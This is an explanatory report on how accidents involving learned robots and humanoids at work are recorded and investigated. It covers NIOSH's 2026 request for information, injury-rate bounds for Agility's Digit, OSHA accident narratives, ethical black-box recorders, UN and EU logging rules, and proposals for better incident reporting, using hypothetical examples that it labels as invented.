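- **A near miss, September 2026.** A Unitree robot almost kicked an engineer in the face during a test in China, as iefimerida's *Ρομπότ εκτός ελέγχου ρίχνει κλωτσιές σε μηχανικό σε δοκιμαστική λειτουργία* (2026) reported.

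These videos are decent evidence that humanoids can move violently near people. But a video can't show whether the movement came from a learned model, a faulty sensor or someone's command. No one can use the videos to calculate how often this happens either, because people share videos of robots kicking engineers much more often than videos of uneventful tests.

In a lawsuit, a whistleblower has accused the humanoid maker Figure AI of gutting an internal safety plan before showing its robot to investors, according to the blog Failure First. No court has established the claim. If true, it would be evidence of how the company managed risk, but it would not show that the robot injured anyone.

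In another case, an engineer is seeking about $51 million from Tesla and the robot manufacturer FANUC over an injury at Tesla's plant in Fremont, California. The Asia Business Daily's *Factory Robot Arm Malfunctions, Severely Injures Worker* carries a picture of Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, although the machine involved was a factory arm. Someone tallying humanoid injuries from news coverage could easily count this case by mistake.

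### NIOSH asks for evidence

On November 23, 2026, NIOSH published a request in the Federal Register for information about humanoid robots at work. Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Asks for Input on Keeping Workers Safe Around Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that the notice contains eight questions and proposes no new rules.

NIOSH wants to know which hazards of humanoid robots deserve the most attention, how to test the robots' safety under realistic conditions, and which safety controls and design features to prioritize. It also asks which tasks humanoids could do, how their risks and benefits compare with those of other robots, and how they might affect workers' trust and workload. The agency thinks experience with fixed robots may not fully answer these questions, because humanoids can walk, operate under remote control or autonomously, and run software that changes.

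In 2018, a year after setting up its robotics research center, NIOSH asked more broadly about research priorities for all workplace robots (NIOSH's *Request for Information about Occupational Robotics Research Prioritization* (2018)). The new request suggests that the agency doesn't think the hazards of humanoids are well understood. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards lag behind the technology.

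Comments are due by February 22, 2027. NIOSH treats all submissions as public information, so a company that keeps records of near misses may be reluctant to send them.

### What 65,000 hours can show

Agility Robotics makes Digit, a two-legged robot that moves bins and parts in factories and warehouses. As of September 2026, the company had logged more than 65,000 hours of operation and was working at nine customer sites, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). The article gives no injury count.

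Suppose Digit had hurt nobody. Its true injury rate could still be well above zero, because even a fairly dangerous robot can go a long time without an accident. The rule of three gives a rough upper limit. If injuries happen independently at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of having none in T hours is e^(−rT). The upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

e^(−rT) = 0.05

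rT = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3

r ≈ 3 ÷ T

For 65,000 hours, the limit is 3 ÷ 65,000, or about 0.000046 injuries per hour, which is 9.2 per 200,000 robot-hours. Safety statistics often use 200,000 hours because 100 full-time employees work about that long in a year. But those hours are worked by people, so Digit's figure isn't directly comparable with a factory's injury rate.

Agility would need 600,000 hours without an injury to lower the limit to one injury per 200,000 hours. With one injury in the first 65,000 hours, the limit would be about 14.6 per 200,000 hours.

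A more serious problem is that customers had to keep the earlier Digits behind physical barriers, so probably nobody was within a robot's reach for most of those hours. If someone was close enough to be hurt 1% of the time (an invented figure), the relevant exposure would be only 650 hours. The upper limit would then be more than 900 injuries per 200,000 hours of shared space, which rules out very little.

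The new model, Digit 5, can work without barriers. It uses sensors and AI to detect people nearby, then stops or sits down to avoid a collision. Its safety near people therefore depends on functions that got little testing while robots worked behind barriers. It also has redesigned legs and can carry 50 pounds, up from about 35. According to the article, legged humanoids are less predictable and riskier near people than similar robots on wheels. They can also fall over if they lose power, so cutting the power is not always safe.

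### An ordinary "struck by robot" entry

On February 5, 2019, a worker troubleshooting a laser entered a machine and closed its interlocked door. A robotic arm then struck the worker and ruptured their intestines. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* reproduces the short OSHA account, which doesn't explain why the arm moved. Closing the door may have allowed the machine to run. The same account would also have fit a learned robot that behaved unexpectedly.

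Other records contain even less. The Information reported that a robot at Tesla's Texas factory pinned an engineer against a surface and dug its claws into his back and arm (summarized in Fortune, 2023). Tesla's injury report to the county described a "laceration, cut or open wound" from a robot.

The accidents in this table are invented, but each follows from a type of failure that learned robots can have.

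| Type of failure | Possible accident | Likely entry |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar scene | Under new lighting, a robot misses a shelf and drops a casting on a worker's foot | Struck by falling object, perhaps with no mention of a robot |
| Different behavior on a repeat run | An arm swings wider than usual and hits a worker standing in the usual place | Struck by robot; worker stood too close |
| Misread instruction | A robot sent to fetch an empty bin lifts a full one that a worker is sorting | Struck by bin or robot |
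| Carrying on after an error | A worker reaches for a dropped part as the robot tries again | Caught in robot while clearing a jam |
| Changed behavior after an update | A robot that used to wait for a worker to let go of a part now pulls it away early | Hand injured while handling a part |

All five could be mistaken for ordinary accidents. The mistake would matter least in the jam case, because following the usual advice to cut the power before reaching in would have prevented the injury anyway.

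Leaving the robot's behavior out of an injury record would matter most after a software update. Suppose an update made robots pull parts away from workers too early. A supervisor who read only that a worker had hurt a hand while handling a part might order gloves or retraining, while every other robot with the new software kept pulling parts away early. An investigator could find the pattern by comparing injuries before and after the update, but only if they knew which robots had received it and when.

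Existing records may already include some accidents like these. But the main American counts of robot injuries end in 2022 or earlier, when few learned robots worked in factories, so the lack of clear cases in them isn't evidence that learned robots are safe.

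## What should a report on a learned robot's accident contain?

A good report on a learned robot's accident lets someone at another site work out whether the same thing could happen there. It should include facts that current workplace forms don't collect, such as the software version, what had recently changed, and where the system had located people just before the injury. New UN and European rules will require manufacturers to record some of these facts, but mainly for cars and a small group of machines.

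### A software change in 2019

On May 24, 2019, a worker was labeling pallets beside an automated guided vehicle. Someone had changed the vehicle's software so that it treated an area it used to avoid as "free". The vehicle put down a pallet of tile there and pinned her against another pallet. A co-worker tried the emergency stop at the back of the vehicle, but the stop failed. She went to hospital with a dislocated and fractured hip. The Machine Record's *Employee Dislocates And Fractures Hip When Pinned By AGV* reproduces OSHA's short account of the accident.

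Few workplace accounts mention a software change. This one is a clearer factory example of a change removing a protection than the disabled laser scanner in Alabama. The worker was doing a routine job, so lockout rules wouldn't have protected her.

Still, an employer with the same vehicle couldn't tell from this account what to fix. It leaves out who made the change, when they made it, whether they knew people worked there, and whether the vehicle had sensors that could detect someone beside its load. "Failed" could mean that the button was broken, that the co-worker didn't press it properly, or that the vehicle stopped but left her trapped because stopping it doesn't move the pallet back.

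OSHA's accident summaries have much the same fields whatever the machine. The 1995 summary *Employee's hip fractured when struck by forklift* lists an employer, a date, industry codes, a narrative and keywords such as "loading" and "fracture". According to the narrative, the forklift's driver was rolling backward and turning to line up with a truck when he heard a yell. Investigators presumably learned this by asking him. With a driverless vehicle, they have to get the equivalent facts from its logs.

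### The same accident with the gaps filled in

The 2019 vehicle probably followed a written program. In the table, we assume instead that a learned model chose where to put each pallet. Everything in the last column is invented.

| Field | In the 2019 account | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Model and software version | Make of vehicle only | Placement model 4.2, safety controller 2.0 |
| Recent changes | An area became "free" | Contractor opened bay 6 on May 22 to add storage, without asking who worked there |
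| Instruction given | Nothing | "Put pallet 118 in the nearest free bay" |
| Sensor data | Nothing | Scanner and camera data from 60 seconds before contact to 5 minutes after |
| Estimated position of people | Nothing | One person 2.9 meters away until 8 seconds before contact, then nobody |
| Chosen action | Put the pallet in the area | Chose bay 6 (score 0.81) over bay 9 (0.77) |
| State of safety systems | Rear emergency stop "failed" | Scanner working but blocked by the load; broken wire at the rear stop button |
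| Human interventions | Co-worker tried the rear stop | Co-worker pressed the rear button after 3 seconds and the front one after 14 |
| Behavior after contact | Pinned the worker | Kept pushing until the front button cut the power |
| Fleet exposure | Nothing | 2 emergency stops in 600 vehicle-hours since the change; 3 in the 12,000 hours before it |

In this version, the employer has at least three things to fix: the way contractors open new areas, the scanner's blind spot behind a load, and the stop button. The vehicle should also stop pushing when it meets unexpected resistance.

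The version number lets other owners check whether they have the same software. The list of changes has to include maps, speed limits and safety settings as well as the model, because in 2019 the important change was apparently a single setting. The instruction helps show whether the model misinterpreted it or correctly followed a bad instruction.

Investigators need both the sensor data and the system's estimate of where people were. If the camera images show the worker but the estimate doesn't, the software failed to recognize her. If she is missing from both, the vehicle needs another sensor. If she appears in both and the vehicle chose bay 6 anyway, the problem is in planning. The log should also record the model's command and the vehicle's movement, since a vehicle that keeps rolling after a command to stop may have bad brakes.

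Safety systems need their own entry because they are often separate from the learned model and can fail independently of it. The entry on human interventions should include failed attempts and anything a remote operator did. The report should also describe what the robot did after contact, because some of the worst harm happens then, as in the Cruise dragging and the 1984 death in which a robot kept pressing on its operator.

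The exposure figures help show whether the change made accidents more likely. The vehicles had 0.25 emergency stops per 1,000 hours before the change and 3.3 afterward (two stops in 600 hours), about 13 times as many. At the old rate, the chance of two or more stops in 600 hours is about 1%. But one of the two stops is the accident that prompted the comparison, so that figure overstates the evidence. Without the accident, one stop remains, and the chance of at least one in 600 hours at the old rate is 14%. These numbers would justify a closer look at the change but wouldn't prove that it was the cause.

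### Why a replay may not repeat the accident

With the recorded images and a copy of the model, an investigator could check whether the model makes the same choice again. A written program with identical inputs usually would. A learned model might not, for several reasons:

- If the log doesn't include the random noise that a model started from, or the number that generated it, the replay will start from different noise.
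- The recorder may have compressed the images or saved fewer per second than the model received.
- Once the replayed robot moves differently, the recorded images no longer match its position.
- The manufacturer may have replaced the model since the accident.

If the replay had an independent 98% chance of matching the original at each step, it would match for an entire 40-step task only 45% of the time (0.98⁴⁰).

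The logged commands are therefore better evidence of what the robot did than any replay. Replays are more useful for estimating how often the model would make the same choice again. Suppose an investigator feeds the model the last images before its decision 1,000 times, with fresh noise each time, and it chooses the occupied bay 30 times. If the previous version of the model chooses that bay only twice in 1,000 runs, the update is a likely cause. This method works for a single decision, but testing the whole movement would require a simulator or a real robot, because the images would change as the robot moved.

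The manufacturer would have to keep its old models for this to be possible. That should take little storage, since a model made up of three billion two-byte numbers takes up six gigabytes.

### Black boxes for robots

In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box", a flight data recorder for robots. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft standard for robots that interact with people. The recorder takes in data from the robot's sensors, motors and decision software but sends nothing back, so it can't interfere with the robot's operation. When its storage is full, new records overwrite the oldest.

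The draft has fields for many of the facts in the table above, including the position the controller requested for each motor and the position the motor reached. But almost all the operational fields are optional, so a robot could meet the draft standard with a log that has correct times and no information about what it sensed or did. The robot's version number is optional too, and a manufacturer would have to use a custom field to record a change like the one in 2019.

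Another optional field holds a code for each decision and the reason for it. This suits a hand-written program, which might record that it started a cycle because the gate had closed, but a learned model may have no comparable reason to record.

The draft also uses a simple checksum for its records, which can reveal accidental damage but offers little protection against tampering, because someone who edits a record can calculate a new checksum to match. Winfield and colleagues published the draft as a first version for comment, so these problems can be fixed in a later version.

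The length of the recording also matters. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) reports that aircraft recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data, while a car's may keep as little as 30 seconds. In the 1984 death, at least 10 minutes passed before anyone went to look. A 30-second loop would have overwritten the collision by then, unless the impact had triggered a save. Even a 25-hour recording could miss a setting that someone changed two days earlier, so software changes need a separate log that is kept for years.

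### UN rules for automated cars

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. Vehicles must carry a data recorder, and manufacturers must monitor and report how their vehicles perform on the road, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft text went further than the ethical black box in some ways. It required tamper protection, standard data formats, and the manufacturer's help in interpreting the data, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

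An April correction to the draft required camera images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, 2026). That would have covered the whole approach at Tempe, where the Uber car's radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The group working on the recorder had also approved definitions for "detected objects" by February, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026). These definitions could help investigators see what the software had detected as well as what was in front of the cameras.

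Near misses are harder to capture because something has to trigger the recorder. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, by the British transport research company TRL, calls it a challenge to define a data set that covers near misses and emergency maneuvers. When a Waymo drove past the school bus in Austin, there was no impact and possibly no hard braking to trigger a recording.

The forum produced two legal texts. One is a global technical regulation that the United States and other countries can copy into their own law, though Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't. The other is for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale. The United Nations (2026) sent countries a notice about this second text on July 30, and it will take effect in late January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. UN News had expected the rules to take effect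 in about a month.

Neither text covers factory robots or warehouse vehicles.

### The EU's machinery and AI rules

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 20, 2027, comes closer to covering the 2019 accident. It requires a log of interventions and of safety software versions uploaded after the machine's sale, available for five years after each upload. Software-based safety systems must also record data on their safety decisions, and this data must be kept for a year.

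These logs might not have contained the 2019 change. If the "free" area was part of the navigation software, a manufacturer might argue that it wasn't safety software. The one-year log could also be incomplete. It could show that a robot's person-detection system found nobody nearby, but it might contain nothing from the learned model that chose the movement.

In CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026), machinery makers asked the EU to postpone the regulation's cybersecurity rules until December 2027. The EU amended the regulation in July but did not make that change. In August, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French body that follows workplace risks in Europe, still gave the January start date.

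The EU's AI Act separately requires companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems to tell national authorities about serious incidents, such as those that kill or seriously injure someone. The July amendments, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved AI in machinery out of the Act's main regime. The European Commission must write equivalent requirements, including those on logs and incident reports, into the Machinery Regulation. These must apply by August 2, 2028, a year after all of the AI Act's rules were originally due to apply.

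The high-risk category may include few robots. A machine is high-risk only if it already belongs to a category subject to outside assessment and its AI either has a safety role or could endanger people by failing. The UK government expects relatively few machines to meet these conditions at present, according to *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) by Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy.

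A learned system that detects people would have a safety role, but a learned model that only moves an arm is harder to classify. Its failure could injure someone, yet the new rules exclude AI used solely for automation or efficiency from the definition of a safety function. The Commission could settle how to classify such a model, and could also decide what a robot has to log. *Article 12* of the AI Act requires automatic logs, but its detailed list of minimum contents applies only to remote biometric identification, such as face recognition.

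### Learning from near misses

None of these European duties would require a report about a robot that almost hit someone. Aviation has had a system for reporting near misses since 1976. Pilots, mechanics and others can send a confidential report to NASA, which removes identifying details before adding it to a public database. The aviation regulator generally won't penalize someone for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days. Accidents and crimes don't qualify for this protection.

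The scheme works partly because NASA doesn't enforce the rules. A factory version would need a different kind of protection. OSHA can't fine workers, so a promise of leniency from OSHA wouldn't protect them. A worker who reached into a moving robot's path has more reason to fear the employer, so the scheme would have to prevent the employer from finding out who reported it or punishing them for it.

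Voluntary reports also can't establish the rate of near misses, since nobody knows how many go unreported. They would be most useful for finding hazards that no sensor detects, such as a newly opened bay where people still work.

| System | Would it have captured the 2019 software change? | Does it cover near misses? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical black box | Only in a custom field | Yes, if someone saves the log in time | Voluntary draft from 2022 |
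| UN recorder for automated cars | No, road vehicles only | Depends on what triggers it | Approval rules due in late January 2027 unless too many countries object |
| Confidential reports, as in aviation | If someone noticed the change and reported it | Yes | Established in aviation |
| EU machinery logs | If the setting counted as safety software | May keep the data, but nobody has to report it | Apply from January 20, 2027 |
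| EU serious-incident reports | If the vehicle counted as high-risk | No | Machinery version due by August 2, 2028 |

### Objections to fuller reports

Storage is unlikely to be the main cost. A robot with three cameras that each save ten 50-kilobyte images a second would produce about 130 gigabytes a day, which an ordinary drive can hold. Skilled staff are more expensive, and CECIMO points out that small manufacturers need time to recruit or train experts. This is a reasonable argument for phasing in the rules and requiring a full report only after an injury or a serious near miss.

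Companies may also worry about revealing how their software works, but most of the fields in the table describe what the robot did, which people standing nearby could often have seen. The NTSB published a second-by-second account of how Uber's software classified the woman in Tempe, without publishing the software. An investigator who needs to run the model could do so under a confidentiality agreement.

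Liability is a more serious obstacle. In the United States, workers' compensation usually prevents an injured worker from suing the employer, but the worker can still sue the robot's manufacturer, so the company with the best data often has the most to lose from sharing it. Federal law deals with a similar problem in transport by keeping the NTSB's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, although lawyers can still use the underlying facts. Such a rule for robots would encourage some companies to cooperate. It shouldn't cover the logs, because an injured worker may have no other way to show what happened.

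Workers also have reason to object, because a robot that records everything around it records how fast they work and when they take breaks. The ethical black box draft includes a field for sound from the robot's microphones. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) listed privacy among the unsolved questions about such recorders, along with what to record and for how long.

Overwriting the data unless there is an incident would help protect workers, as would banning its use for discipline or productivity targets. Encrypting the original images and letting only investigators open them would be better than blurring people's faces, because the model received the originals and a replay with blurred images might give a different result.

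Too many reports could also make the important ones harder to find. If 500 robots each made two protective stops a day, there would be 365,000 stops a year, and nobody would read a narrative about each. Companies could report monthly counts of stops by software version, and write full reports only on contacts with people and a random one in a thousand stops. This would produce 365 stop reports a year, and the monthly counts would still show a sudden rise after an update. Those counts would have to be public. The FDA's summaries of device problems also saved work, but for years surgeons could not see the thousands of stapler incidents they covered.

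### Who keeps the data, and who investigates?

After a robot accident, the employer usually has the machine and access to the witnesses, while the manufacturer has the model and perhaps the only software that can read the logs. Either could lose or delete important evidence. One solution is to require both to save copies immediately and send a regulator a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, a short code calculated from the file's contents that would change if anyone edited the file. The regulator could then check whether the files had been altered without having to store them.

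Reports could come in two stages. An employer calling OSHA within 24 hours could say whether a robot was involved, give its model and software version, and say when anyone last changed its software or settings. The manufacturer could supply the rest within a month. Answering the early questions would take a few minutes, and the answers would have made the 2019 case much easier to find and compare with others.

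OSHA can inspect the workplace, but it mainly enforces employers' duties and can't order a robot manufacturer to recall faulty software as NHTSA can with cars. The NTSB investigates transport accidents, not factory ones. In the EU, market surveillance authorities can act against manufacturers, so they would be better able to deal with a fault that affects many sites.

The closest American model is probably FACE, the program through which NIOSH and several state agencies investigate workplace deaths. Schoonover and colleagues describe its investigations as voluntary and anonymous, which makes it easier for employers to talk. But a manufacturer could refuse to hand over its logs, and the program would normally not cover the 2019 accident because the worker survived. FACE would need to cover nonfatal injuries and have a legal right to the data. It could keep the employer anonymous, but it would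 have to publish the robot's model and software version so that other users could check theirs.

Researchers have begun to rehearse such investigations. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes an accident staged with volunteers, one of whom wore a powered exoskeleton. Other volunteers acted as investigators, who interviewed the wearer and witnesses and then considered their accounts alongside the black box data. Both kinds of evidence would have mattered in the 2019 case. If the co-worker remembered pressing the rear button and the log showed no signal from it, investigators would know to check the wiring.
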